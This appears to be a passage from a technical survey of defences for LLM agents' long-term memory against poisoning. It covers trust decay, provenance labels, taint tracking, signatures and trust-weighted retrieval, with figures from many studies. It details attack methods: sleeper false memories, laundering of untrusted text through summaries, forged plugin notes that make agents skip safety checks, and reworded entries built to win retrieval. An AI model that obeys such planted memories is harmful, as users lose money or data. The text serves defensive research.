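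Rewriting is another way for content to outlast its original entry. If an agent retrieves a malicious instruction, follows it and then writes a summary of the session, the summary contains the instruction but has a new date. Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They use "persistence" for cases where a later session retrieves an entry from the attack session, and "propagation" for cases where a later session retrieves the instruction from an entry that the system wrote or altered after the attack session. The table gives their results for tasks within one domain. Another model had repeatedly reworded the malicious text to work well against each memory system.

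| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the instruction | Of these: original entry only | Newer entry only | Both | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93.4% | 37.2% | 13.3% | 49.6% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 30.6% | 62.7% | 17.5% | 19.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 72.2% | 46.5% | 0.6% | 52.9% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 71.7% | 53.9% | 4.3% | 41.7% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 92.8% | 47.7% | 12.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |

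Newer entries were involved in 37% to 63% of the retrievals, depending on the system, up from 18% to 40% before the rewording. If decay counts age from each entry's own date, the instruction would remain in these cases after the original had expired. A copy written on day 29 lasts until day 59, and acting on it can produce another copy. One matching task a month could then be enough to keep the instruction in memory.

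The experiment probably understates the problem for agents that summarise their entire context window, because they would also copy retrieved text that they had ignored. Yang and colleagues left retrieved memories out of each session's saved record, so a copy could arise only from what the agent did, said or read during the task.

The obvious remedy is to give a new entry the date of the oldest entry it draws on. The system would need to know which entries contributed, but summaries tend to lose that information. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tested a defence that traces an entry's lineage and found that summarising and echoing defeated it in 47% of cases. Inherited dates would also make a genuine fact count as old even if the user had just confirmed it, unless the system treated confirmation separately.

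A decay rule that only affected search results would not change stored text that an agent receives in every session without ranking. In the runs that mixed tasks from different domains, obedience declined over later sessions in four of the five systems, but with Letta it stayed at about 15%, even more than 30 sessions after the attack. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the block of core memory that Letta supplies in every session.

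### Entries that lie dormant

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes a delayed attack called sleeper memory poisoning, in which a document causes the assistant to store a made-up fact about the user. The false memory has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant. One example is a supposed preference for having exported files uploaded to a certain address. When the model itself controlled what to save, the attack planted false memories about preferences and behaviour in 99.8% of attempts on GPT-5.5 and 64.2% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. For memories meant to trigger actions by an agent, the figures were 91.5% and 6.5%.

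The researchers then started new conversations, half of them related to the false memory and half unrelated. The ranges cover six models:

| Purpose of the false memory | Later conversation | Retrieved | Used, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence answers | Related | 90–95% | 42–85% |
| Influence answers | Unrelated | 3–8% | 0–6% |
| Trigger an action | Related | 94–98% | 60–89% |
| Trigger an action | Unrelated | 13–18% | 6–17% |

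The false memory becomes active when its topic comes up. Whether it expires before then depends on how often the user raises the topic. Pulipaka and colleagues report no test with a delay of days or weeks, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose a topic comes up at random and the entry expires after 30 days without a refresh. If the topic comes up once a week on average, the chance that it comes up before the entry expires is 99%. The chance is 28% for a topic that comes up every three months and about 8% for one that comes up once a year.

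Decay would therefore stop most attacks on a user's annual tax return but hardly any on their weekly shopping. An attacker who has planted the same text in thousands of assistants might be satisfied with an 8% success rate. The user's genuine notes about last year's tax return would also have expired, which gives the developer a reason to set a longer half-life for such facts. False facts of the same kind would then last longer too.

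Setting half-lives by type of fact is generally vulnerable because the attacker writes the text from which the system infers the type. Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood's system never decays "core anchors" such as the user's identity, so a false memory that passed for one would never decay either. However, Pulipaka and colleagues found invented personal attributes harder to plant than commercial preferences, so the attacker may have to accept a lower chance of storage for a memory that lasts longer.

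The attacker can also make false memories more likely to be retrieved. Pulipaka and colleagues had a model reword each one to bring its embedding closer to a set of likely questions, with a second check to ensure that the meaning stayed the same. In a system with refresh, a memory that matches more questions would also have its decay reset more often. There is little direct evidence for any of this yet. *MemPoison* (2026), another benchmark for attacks on agent memory, leaves temporal decay and other mechanisms to future work.

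### Decaying only the suspicious entries

If uniform decay removes the genuine entries that protect the agent, one alternative is to decay entries selectively. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called DREAM. It gives every entry a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the entry's similarity to a query by that weight. Between tasks, it repeatedly tests all the entries and adjusts their weights.

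Each cycle begins by adding a little random noise to every embedding. The idea is that a malicious entry, which the attacker has shaped to attract certain queries, will hold its position less firmly than a genuine one. DREAM scores each entry by adding three terms. The first is the similarity between the embedding before and after the noise. The second compares that similarity with how close the noisy embedding lies to the average of the whole store. Liu and colleagues call the third "semantic coherence":

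coherence = e^(2 × (similarity before and after noise − 1))

An entry is suspicious if its total is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean. Its suspicion score then rises by the size of the shortfall, and halves in each cycle that the entry passes.

DREAM also keeps a running record of how useful each entry has been, c, by sharing out credit for successful tasks among the entries that the agent retrieved. If an entry passes the noise test and c is above 0.5, its weight moves back towards 1. In every other case the weight shrinks:

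new weight = old weight × e^(−λ), where λ = λ0 × (1 + k × suspicion) × (1 − c)

For the medical-records agent, Liu and colleagues set λ0 to 0.4 and k to 10. At these values, an entry with full suspicion and no record of use keeps about 1% of its weight after one cycle.

They tested DREAM against two attacks, AgentPoison and MINJA. The medical agent worked with two databases of hospital records, eICU and MIMIC-III, and a second agent answered general-knowledge questions from StrategyQA. With GPT-5.4-mini the results were:

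| Attack | Task | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, DREAM | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | eICU | 100% | 2.1% | 70.8% | 85.0% |
| AgentPoison | MIMIC-III | 100% | 0% | 54.6% | 62.3% |
| AgentPoison | StrategyQA | 60% | 0% | 26.2% | 61.2% |
| MINJA | eICU | 90.7% | 1.6% | 69.5% | 77.0% |
| MINJA | MIMIC-III | 63.4% | 0% | 44.2% | 49.1% |
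| MINJA | StrategyQA | 90.8% | 12.0% | 28.5% | 58.4% |

These results are very good, and DREAM beat the four competing defences on both measures in most of these tests. There were exceptions on StrategyQA. A language model that audited retrieved memories stopped MINJA completely, and with a different retriever, DREAM's accuracy under AgentPoison was 36.5%, below all four competitors.

The defence depends on the diagnosis, which looks fragile. When Liu and colleagues removed the noise, the attack on eICU succeeded 99.5% of the time. When they varied the base decay rate λ0, attack success was below 4% for every value they tried from 0.1 to 0.6, about 99% at 0.7 and 0.8, and below 1% at 0.9. If the method worked for the stated reason, attack success shouldn't rise and fall so sharply. The accuracies in the table for AgentPoison on eICU and StrategyQA also match the best settings in this sensitivity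 test, so a developer with a new agent and no labelled attacks to tune on may get worse results.

Removing the coherence term raised the attack's retrieval rate on eICU from 2% to 82%, which is also odd, because the term adds no separate evidence about meaning. It depends only on the similarity before and after noise, which the total already includes. It therefore ranks entries in the same order as that similarity and can only change how much the similarity counts.

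Decay can also harm genuine entries. If the totals roughly follow a bell curve, about 21% of entries fall more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean even in a store with no malicious entries. An entry that passes the noise test can still lose most of its weight. If it has never helped with a task, its c is zero, so at λ0 = 0.4 it loses a third of its weight per cycle and keeps under 2% after the ten cycles in one forgetting step. It recovers only if its running average share of the credit for successful tasks exceeds half, which is difficult if several entries usually contribute. In the published plots the genuine entries stay near full weight, so they presumably had a good record of use.

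DREAM counts cycles and ignores an entry's age, so it loses the fixed limit on exposure. A malicious entry that passes the noise test and earns credit can stay at full weight permanently. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the test works could try to write entries that pass it, though they consider this difficult for the attackers in current studies. A plain false statement might pass without that knowledge. For example, one entry in Karunanidhi's test gives a user's playlist count as 15 instead of 20. Its embedding would probably be almost the same as a correct entry's, so noise would move both by about the same amount.

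## Where trust scores come from and how they can be forged

Decay can only lower a score that the system has already assigned, so an injected entry that starts with higher base trust stays above the cut-off for longer. Attackers therefore have good reason to forge base trust. A system can derive base trust from an entry's text, its author's past behaviour, or the channel the entry came through.

### Scoring the text

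Nous, Singh's memory system, which stores probabilities instead of plain facts, can score how sure a statement sounds. A language model reads each claim and, without checking whether it is true, returns a reliability score between 0 and 1. Hedges such as "maybe" or "if I recall" lower the score, and words such as "confirmed" or "definitely" raise it.

Judging a statement's reliability by how confident it sounds works as long as people who sound sure are usually right. Singh wrote 60 scenarios in which a fact changes over several statements, some of them false, and tested whether each memory method returned the current value. Where confidence matched truth, weighting statements by reliability gave the right answer every time, compared with 90% of the time for a language model that read every statement and 67% for keeping the newest statement. In one group of scenarios, Singh hedged the true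 statements and made the false ones sound confident. Weighting by reliability was never right in that group, while keeping the newest statement was right 42% of the time.

If a trust score is based on a text's wording, an attacker can control it by writing confidently. In Singh's test, false claims in the style of "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified" had a mean score of 0.96, while hedged wording scored 0.25. Singh wrote both the attack and the scorer, so these figures don't show that any particular product would fail. Some malicious entries also received a trust score of 1.0 in Sunil and colleagues' medical-records test.

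Scoring entries for maliciousness instead of confidence has a similar problem. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Yedidel Louck had a language model rate entries from 0 to 100 for maliciousness and varied the score at which the system blocks an action. The attacks used content reworded or repeated until it looked like ordinary notes.

| Blocking threshold | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed |
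|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 33.3% |
| 20 | 18.5% | 85.2% |
| 75 | 25.9% | 100% |
| 100 | 55.6% | 100% |

The test was small, with 81 attacks and 27 legitimate actions, but no threshold came close to separating the two. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, had similar trouble with a detector that measures how familiar an entry looks compared with the agent's ordinary notes. Genuine notes scored between 0.111 and 0.286 and reworded forgeries between 0.100 and 0.294, so some forgeries looked more ordinary than real notes.

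A better scorer can't fully solve this. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove a limit for any check that sees a text but not who wrote it:

share of genuine records accepted − share of forged records accepted ≤ TV

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of genuine and forged records. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.3, a check that accepts 95% of genuine records must also accept at least 65% of forged ones. If the attacker copies the format and typical values of genuine records exactly, the distance is 0 and the check accepts both equally often. Planted instructions are easier to catch because genuine records rarely contain orders to an AI model.

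### Scoring the writer

If several agents share a memory, the system can keep a score for each of them. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes an open-source memory of this kind that runs on the user's own computer. Every agent starts with a trust of 1.0, and each signal about its behaviour changes the score:

new trust = old trust + δ / (1 + 0.01 × n)

Here n is the number of signals so far, and δ depends on the kind of signal:

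| Signal | δ |
|---|---|
| Low error rate | +0.02 |
| Verified recall | +0.015 |
| Consistent write | +0.01 |
| Contradictory write | −0.02 |
| Unusual burst of activity | −0.025 |
| Flagged content | −0.03 |

By default, the system blocks an agent from writing or deleting once its trust falls below 0.3. If every write by a new agent is flagged, its trust falls to 0.304 after 26 writes and 0.280 after 27, so it can make 27 bad writes before the system blocks it.

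Bhardwaj calls the term 1 / (1 + 0.01 × n) a decay factor, but it depends on the number of signals, not time, so an agent that does nothing for a year keeps its score. The factor makes each new signal count for less. After 100 signals, a flagged write lowers trust by 0.015 instead of 0.03. If trust can't rise above 1.0, it takes 53 flagged writes to bring an agent with 100 good signals below 0.3, and about 290 for one with 1,000. A long good record therefore lets an attacker make more flagged writes before the agent's score falls below 0.3.

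The penalties are larger than the rewards, but three consistent writes still roughly cancel one flagged write. An agent could therefore make a quarter of its writes malicious and hold its score almost steady, even if the system flags every one. If the system misses a plausible false statement, that statement may count as a consistent write and raise the score.

Bhardwaj tested a different rule, so the results don't show how well this one works. In the tests, each simulated agent's trust score is the mean of a Beta distribution. It starts at 0.667, rises with good signals and falls with bad ones. After 200 operations, honest agents averaged about 0.95 and a constant poisoner had 0.048. A "sleeper" that behaved well for 100 operations and then turned malicious fell from 0.902 to 0.249, low enough to be blocked. Bhardwaj doesn't report how many malicious entries it had stored by then.

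Each entry records its writer's trust at the time of writing, so the sleeper's first malicious entries would carry a score of around 0.9. An operator who discovers the attack can find them, since the system also records which agent wrote each entry. But a score for the writer is of little use in a personal assistant where one agent writes everything, because it can't distinguish a note based on the user's words from one based on a web page.

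### Scoring the channel

Provenance can distinguish trusted entries from untrusted ones. Karunanidhi's system labels messages from the user and the system's configuration as trusted, and tool output, web content and writes from other agents as untrusted. A component that stores an entry can't give it more trust than the component itself has. The label doesn't depend on a judgement of the text, so clever wording can't change it.

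Singh combines provenance with the wording score:

trust = min(provenance, content)

A confident claim from a web page, with a provenance score of 0.2 and a content score of 0.96, gets a trust score of 0.2. A hedged remark from the user, with scores of 0.9 and 0.25, gets 0.25. Wording can lower the trust score but can't raise it above the provenance score.

Singh tested the rule in a simulation in which four trusted statements establish a fact and an attacker then adds false statements through a channel with a trust of 0.2. The table gives the attack success rate over 400 trials per setting.

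| How the memory chooses a value | 1 false statement | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest statement | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Most frequent value | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Weighted by wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weighted by min(provenance, content) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Singh gave the false statements the same source trust as the true ones, attack success returned to 100%, so the protection came from the channel label, not the probability calculation.

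The calculation explains why repetition didn't help. If there are only two possible values, each false statement with trust r multiplies the odds of the false value by r / (1 − r). At r = 0.5 this factor is 1, so a false statement has no effect however often the attacker repeats it. Above 0.5, enough repetition always makes the false value more likely than the true one. If each of the four true statements has a trust of 0.9, the odds in favour of the truth start at 9^4, or 6,561 to 1. At a channel trust of 0.6, 22 false statements outweigh the true ones. With 50 false statements, a trust of about 0.54 is enough, which fits Singh's finding that the defence fails above about 0.55.

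The formula also shows two weaknesses that the simulation doesn't cover. First, the break-even trust for an attribute with n possible values is 1/n instead of 0.5. With five possible values, the break-even trust is 0.2, so the channel in the simulation would have no margin left. Second, a statement from a channel below the break-even point counts as evidence against its own content. An attacker could in theory repeat the true value on a distrusted channel until the system stopped believing it. Ignoring such statements would prevent this.

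The rule also blocks true corrections. When Singh sent them through a channel with a trust score of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average. It fell to 21% in scenarios with many false statements, but only to 88% where conflicts were rare. The rule could, for example, block a courier's email correctly saying that the user's address is wrong.

Singh assigned all the channel scores by hand. In a real system, the channel can be misleading, as with the "Summarize with AI" prompts that arrive as the user's own message.

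### How content loses its label

Agents often store a rewritten version of what they read. Suppose the shopping assistant reads the false claim about recalled coffee grinders and includes it in its summary of the session. The assistant wrote the summary, so a system that labels entries by their writer gives the claim the assistant's level of trust. Researchers use the term "laundering" for this process, in which untrusted content gains trust by passing through something the system trusts.

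A trusted tool can have the same effect if it returns text that an outsider wrote, as a company's internal search might. When Singh passed the false statements through a trusted tool, attack success rose from 0% to 100%, the same rate as with no defence.

In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often summaries hide the source of outside content. They had small open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, write memories from test cases based on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for attacks on agents. The prompt asked for helpful memories but didn't ask the models to track sources. In 95.8% to 100% of cases, the stored memory presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. Fewer cases led to a harmful action. With Qwen2.5-14B, for example, the attack succeeded in 49% of cases.

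Two leading coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have a related weakness. Both summarise earlier conversation when the context window fills up. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 of these summaries, and every one went back into the conversation as a message from the user. Some security tools use the user's messages to determine what an agent may do, so they would treat the summaries as the user's own wishes.

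In one test, the user had named a payee, and an outside notice gave a different account number as plain data. A security tool that read the summary would have allowed a payment to the notice's account in 91% of cases with one model and 59% with another. It never allowed the payment when it read the user's own words instead. The summarising models often marked planted instructions as suspicious but rarely marked planted data. These summaries stay within one session, but many agents write their long-term memories in the same way.

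### Taint tracking

The usual remedy in computer security is taint tracking, in which a program marks data from an untrusted source and copies the mark to everything it computes from that data. When Singh reset the laundered statements to their original source's trust, attack success fell back to 0%. Nous cannot do this automatically, however, and Singh considers it the hardest part of the defence.

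*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is hard with language models. A paraphrase may share no wording with its source. A poisoned search result can change which tool the agent calls without any of its text appearing in the call. The marks also disappear when a session ends unless the system stores them with the memory.

Their system, NeuroTaint, looks for these connections in an agent's logs. It uses embeddings to compare meanings, and tests whether the agent would still have taken an action if the suspect text had been replaced with something neutral. On their own benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, against 0.522 for an earlier system, FIDES. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) NeuroTaint works after the fact, so it can help clean up a memory store but can't stop the first harmful action.

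Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, track the connections when the agent writes an entry. Each new entry lists the older entries that were in the context window, its "parents", with a weight between 0 and 1 for how much each contributed. The system rates distrust from 0 for trusted to 3 for external:

distrust of new entry = highest distrust among parents with weight above τ

Suppose a summary draws on a user's message (0) and a web page (3), and the threshold τ is 0.3. If the page has a weight of 0.6, the summary gets a 3. If the page has a weight of 0.2, the system ignores it and treats the summary as trusted. MemLineage also treats an entry as trusted if none of its parents has a weight above the threshold, so an attacker who can hide an entry's connection to an untrusted source can get that entry treated as trusted. Developers can reverse this default, but doing so causes more false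 alarms.

Repeated rewriting also weakens the connection. In one test, Ouyang and Hou set the weight at 0.9 for the first rewrite and reduced it by 30% at each further step. The fifth rewrite had a weight of about 0.22, so it would have lost the label under a threshold of 0.3.

The safest option is to give every parent a weight of 1. Ouyang and Hou used this in their main test, where MemLineage stopped all three scripted attacks. But it marks too many memories as external. For example, if the user mentions a new address while a web page is in the context window, the stored address counts as external.

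Xu and colleagues avoid some of this by tracking individual claims. Each claim gets no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it, so the address could keep the user's level of trust while a claim from the page keeps the page's. To link claims to sources, the system matches specific values such as account numbers and web addresses, and if several sources could match, it uses the least trusted. In their tests, no unauthorised high-risk action got through as long as the labels were intact.

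### Binding authority to origin

Louck proposes a stricter design, which can be called origin-bound authority. When the system stores an entry, it records whether the entry came from the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted outside source. Entries from the user or a trusted tool can justify an action such as a payment. The agent's own notes can only inform its answers. Entries from untrusted outside sources have no authority, though they may still appear in answers with their source attached.

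Anything derived from an outside entry also counts as outside, even if the agent rewords it. So does a tool's output if any of the tool's inputs were untrusted. This is a cautious form of taint tracking, so it will also mark some harmless content.

If an action depends on a value from an outside entry, such as an account number, either two independent trusted sources have to confirm the value or the user has to approve that exact action. A company's supplier register and its bank would count as two sources. An attacker gains nothing by planting a claim several times, because copies of the same web page would not count as independent sources.

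Louck checked the design with a model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of steps in a simplified model. The model had three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirmations. The checker proved three results for it:

- If the system decides from an entry's text, or from a record of its sources that a paraphrase can erase, an attacker can cause an unauthorised action by having the agent store, paraphrase and then use the entry.
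- If the system doesn't record the origin at write time, an attacker can also cause an unauthorised action.
- With origin-bound authority and the confirmation rule, none of the model's 3,270 reachable states contains an unauthorised action.

The checker also verified that no single step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. Louck argues by hand that this holds for any number of entries and sessions, but the general case still lacks a complete machine-checked proof.

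All of this assumes that the origin labels are correct, that the confirming sources are independent and that the attacker can't fake the user's approval. Given those assumptions, the third result isn't very surprising, because paraphrasing in the model changes an entry's text and its record of sources, and the design uses neither to decide. These assumptions are hard to meet in a real agent. The "Summarize with AI" prompts violate the first, and when Louck let the attacker control two independent confirming sources, attacks succeeded 67% of the time.

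In tests with eight language models, laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and never with Louck's design. They also succeeded 68% of the time against defences that scored the text. Louck gives SuperLocalMemory as an example of such a defence, but Bhardwaj's rule scores writers, so this result is weak evidence of how well that rule works. The lineage-tracing defence, which worked like MemLineage, failed 47% of the time. In a smaller test, reversing its default stopped laundering by summary, but 74% of attacks through trusted tools still succeeded, and the defence blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear.

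Louck's design allowed every legitimate action that had two confirmations. The user had to approve any that lacked them, such as a payment to a new supplier whose account number appeared only in an emailed invoice. The design also doesn't stop false memories from influencing answers, so the shopping assistant could still steer the user away from the coffee-grinder company because of the false recall.

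### What a signature proves

Digital signatures can protect entries and their labels from later changes. In *SMSR* (2026), a server uses a secret key to compute a tag for each legitimate entry from its text, session and time of writing. When the agent retrieves entries, the system drops any without a valid tag. Someone who can edit the database but lacks the key has at most a 1 in 2^256 chance of producing a valid tag for an entry. Because the tag covers the time of writing, they also can't make an old entry look new to escape decay.

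But most of the attackers in this research get the agent to store something rather than editing the database themselves, and the system then signs the entry like any other. In Ouyang and Hou's tests, signatures on their own stopped entries from an unregistered writer, but not poisoned entries that the agent saved in the normal way or summaries that it derived from outside text. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) adds that signing only the memory does nothing about false tool outputs, which reach the model by another route.

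Rahman and Kim studied an attacker who controls a plugin that has permission to write to memory. The plugin stores a false note implying that the agent has already completed a safety step, such as checking the source of a medical record, so that the agent skips that step. Signatures made almost no difference to how often reworded notes of this kind succeeded. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 100% without any defence and 99% with signatures. It was the same with or without signatures on GPT-4o-mini (99%) and Llama-3.1-8B (44%). The signatures correctly showed that an authorised plugin had written the notes, but they did not show whether the agent had done the check.

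Rahman and Kim's defence keeps a separate log of the safety steps the agent has carried out. Only the code that performs the steps can write to the log. When the agent tries to skip a step that its memory lists as done, the system checks the log for a matching record about the same item. If there is none, the agent must do the step. In their tests, this stopped every attack and never blocked a skip that the log supported.

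The agent can use the log to confirm only its own past actions, not whether the user still lives at Mill Lane. The log also protects only the decisions that developers connect to it. Records in the log never expire, so a source that the agent checked a year ago still counts as checked even if its contents have changed since. Rahman and Kim recommend adding an expiry date or repeating the check.

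## Filtering and ranking retrieved memories by trust

Plain top-k retrieval passes the k entries most similar to the query straight to the model. Trust-aware retrieval adds some steps in between:

1. Fetch more of the most similar entries than the agent needs, for example 20 if it will use five.
2. Compute each candidate's effective trust from its base trust and its age.
3. Drop the candidates whose effective trust is below a cut-off.
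4. Rank the rest by similarity and trust together.
5. Pass the top k to the model.

Sunil and colleagues use both a cut-off and a ranking, whereas Karunanidhi's system, an open-source memory layer named Aegis, relies on the ranking alone.

The first step is necessary because the third can leave too few entries. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, give the condition for a document store. If the system fetches α × k candidates, fewer than k remain when

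share of candidates dropped > 1 − 1/α

With 20 candidates for five places, α is 4, so the system can drop up to 15 candidates and still fill every place. But the dropped entries may cluster around one topic, so α has to be large enough for the worst queries, not just the average one. An attacker who plants 20 false entries about coffee grinders could fill the candidate list for a question about grinders. The cut-off would then drop all 20, and the model would get no entries, even if the store held genuine ones ranked just below them.

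The database can avoid this by applying the cut-off during the search. Xu and colleagues note that a change in an entry's status may then take longer to show up in the results, depending on how the database synchronises its reads. Decay is easy to handle this way if the system never refreshes entries. The system can calculate the date an entry will reach the cut-off when the agent stores it, and the database can skip entries whose date has passed.

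### Cut-offs, weighted sums and quotas

A hard cut-off excludes a distrusted entry however similar it is to the query. A weighted sum combines similarity and trust into one score, so a very similar entry can make up for low trust. A quota reserves most of the k retrieval places for trusted entries, so untrusted ones can fill only the rest.

Hard cut-offs stop most attacks but can also remove most of what the user wanted the agent to remember. In *SAFE-Mem*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested a strict version of Louck's origin-bound design that withholds everything derived from outside content. They stored all 6,240 cases from MPBench, Dash and colleagues' benchmark of memory attacks, in one user's memory. With GPT-5.6-terra, the strict rule cut attack success from 26.7% to 2.7%. But the agent's success at recalling what the user had explicitly asked it to remember fell from 75.9% to 9.6%,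 because most such requests came alongside a document, email or web page. A looser version, which guarded only security-relevant values such as account numbers, left attack success at 39.4% on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 49.8% without a defence.

### How much similarity can outweigh trust

Aegis uses a weighted sum:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + other terms

The other terms cover the entry's past usefulness, its age and its provenance metadata. Trust is 0 for untrusted channels, 0.5 for unknown channels, 0.7 for internal channels such as the user's messages, 0.85 for privileged channels and 1 for the system.

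Suppose an internal entry with similarity s_T competes with an untrusted entry with similarity s_U, and the other terms are equal. The internal entry ranks higher if

w_s × s_T + w_t × 0.7 > w_s × s_U

which is the same as

s_U − s_T < 0.7 × w_t / w_s

The right-hand side is the margin, which is the largest lead in similarity that trust can offset. Karunanidhi released Aegis with w_s at 0.60 and w_t at 0.15, and later corrected them to 0.45 and 0.35. In the example below, the true entry is internal and the false one is untrusted.

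| | Shipped weights | Corrected weights |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.175 | 0.544 |
| Score of the true entry (similarity 0.50) | 0.405 | 0.470 |
| Score of the false entry (similarity 0.82) | 0.492 | 0.369 |

The false entry leads by 0.32 in similarity, the advantage Karunanidhi's false entries gained by copying the wording of the question. The shipped weights can't offset a lead that large, but the corrected ones can.

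The corrected weights also lower the ranking of true entries from untrusted sources. A web page entry that answers the question and has a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.360, while an irrelevant user remark with a similarity of 0.30 scores 0.380 and ranks above it. Even a perfect match from an untrusted source scores at most 0.45, and an internal entry exceeds that once its similarity is above about 0.46. If the store holds at least k internal entries above that similarity, no untrusted entry can reach the model, so the weighted sum has the same effect as a hard cut-off.

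Aegis treats age as a separate term. If a system instead puts effective trust into the formula, decay shrinks the margin between trusted and untrusted entries. With a 30-day half-life, an internal entry's trust falls from 0.7 to 0.35 in a month, and its margin over an entry with zero trust falls from 0.544 to 0.272. The margin drops below 0.32 after about 23 days, and from then on the true entry in the example would rank below the false one even at the corrected weights.

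### Ranking under attack

Karunanidhi tested both settings on 120 questions from LongMemEval. Each question had its own store of about 250 exchanges between a user and an assistant, and Aegis retrieved 15 of them. For each question, a language model made up a wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges that stated it, in one pass and without testing them against the retriever. Aegis labelled these 360 false entries (1.2% of the stored text) untrusted and the genuine conversations internal.

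| Store and ranking | Accuracy | Utility retained | False share of retrieved entries | Questions with a false entry ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.850 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned, trust ignored | 0.300 | 35% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Poisoned, shipped weights | 0.317 | 37% | 20.0% | 87% |
| Poisoned, corrected weights | 0.475 | 56% | 8.8% | 2% |

A false share of 20% means that all three false entries were among the 15 that Aegis retrieved. The shipped weights ranked them slightly lower but did not remove them. With these weights, the agent got two more answers correct out of 120, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80).

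The corrected weights helped, but the agent still lost nearly half its accuracy. A false entry ranked first for only 2% of questions, yet an average of 1.3 false entries per question remained in the context. Ranking a false entry lower therefore seems to offer limited protection if the model still reads it.

### When genuine entries are untrusted

In that experiment, only the false entries were labelled untrusted, so the label identified them. Karunanidhi built two more sets of stores to remove this advantage. Corpus M contained the same false entries, but a fifth of the exchanges that didn't contain the answer were also labelled untrusted. In Corpus N, there was no attack, and the exchanges that contained the answer were the ones labelled untrusted.

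| Corpus | Accuracy, trust ignored | Accuracy, corrected weights | Evidence retrieved, trust ignored | Evidence retrieved, corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.317 | 0.700 | 99.17% | 99.17% |
| N | 0.858 | 0.042 | 99.17% | 0% |

About 94% of the untrusted entries in Corpus M were genuine, so the label was no longer a reliable sign that an entry was false. The defence still more than doubled accuracy, but this overstates its benefit because none of the genuine untrusted entries contained an answer. Excluding them removed 18.7% of the store as distractions, along with the attack. Such distractions matter for questions that combine several sessions, where retrieving 50 entries instead of 15 lowered accuracy from 0.742 to 0.613 even without an attack.

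Corpus N is the opposite extreme because all its evidence comes from untrusted channels, which is rare for real agents. No entry containing the answer reached the model for any of the 120 questions, and 96.2% of the model's answers were explicit refusals to guess. Karunanidhi expects the loss to grow in proportion to the untrusted share, so an agent with 10% of its evidence from untrusted channels would lose about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. That loss might be acceptable for an agent that mostly remembers what its user says, but probably not for one that mainly reads email or documents.

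Genuine untrusted evidence took up less of the context than the attacker's false entries did. In the first experiment, false entries still filled 8.8% of the context at the corrected weights, whereas in Corpus N the untrusted evidence filled none of it. The attacker had written the false entries to match the questions, which ordinary evidence is not written to do. An attacker can also exploit the rule without planting anything false, because getting a genuine fact stored through an untrusted channel instead of a trusted one can make it impossible to retrieve.

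Karunanidhi argues that no weight would work well, because the attacker's lead in similarity is about as large as the ordinary differences between genuine entries. This argument rests on the formula, since the experiments covered only two settings. Halfway between them, with w_s at 0.525 and w_t at 0.25, the margin is 0.333, just enough to offset a lead of 0.32. Untrusted evidence with a similarity of 0.80 would then outrank internal entries with similarities below about 0.47, so some of that evidence might still be retrieved. But the setting would leave almost no margin against a stronger attack, and Karunanidhi's attacker did not try to optimise the wording.

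### Limits on space and time

Karunanidhi proposes a quota instead, which would cap the share of the context that untrusted entries can fill. A false entry couldn't push trusted entries out of their reserved places, however similar it was to the query. Genuine untrusted entries could still reach the model through the remaining places. Karunanidhi hasn't built or tested the quota.

With 15 places, a quota of three would have let in all three false entries for each question, just as having no defence did. A quota of one would reduce the false share to at most 6.7%, below the 8.8% that the corrected weights achieved. But if that one place goes to the most similar untrusted entry, an attacker who copies the question's wording will usually take it. A quota therefore protects trusted evidence but does little for untrusted evidence that competes with the false entries. One place is also too few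 for a question whose answer depends on several untrusted entries.

A system can also limit how long an entry stays in use before a check approves it. In Xu and colleagues' document store, new text is searchable at once, but the system hides it at a deadline unless the check has succeeded. A separate scheduler enforces the deadline, so a backlog of checks can't extend it. In a test with a backlog, the deadline reduced the median number of poisoned retrievals from 34 to 7. Holding back every document until its check finishes avoids this exposure altogether, but genuine documents then took 6.3 seconds to appear instead of about 3 milliseconds.

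In an agent's memory, such a deadline would act like decay that applies only to unchecked entries. An old allergy note that had passed its check would stay available, while an unchecked web claim would expire. The check is the weak point because a false entry that passes it stays in the store indefinitely.

### Filtering by what the user is asking

The same entry can be safe for one question and unsafe for another. Li and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to summarise a review of password managers. The page contains a hidden claim that her team has approved a product named LockNest. That claim belongs in the answer if Alice later asks what was in the review, but not if she asks which product her team should use.

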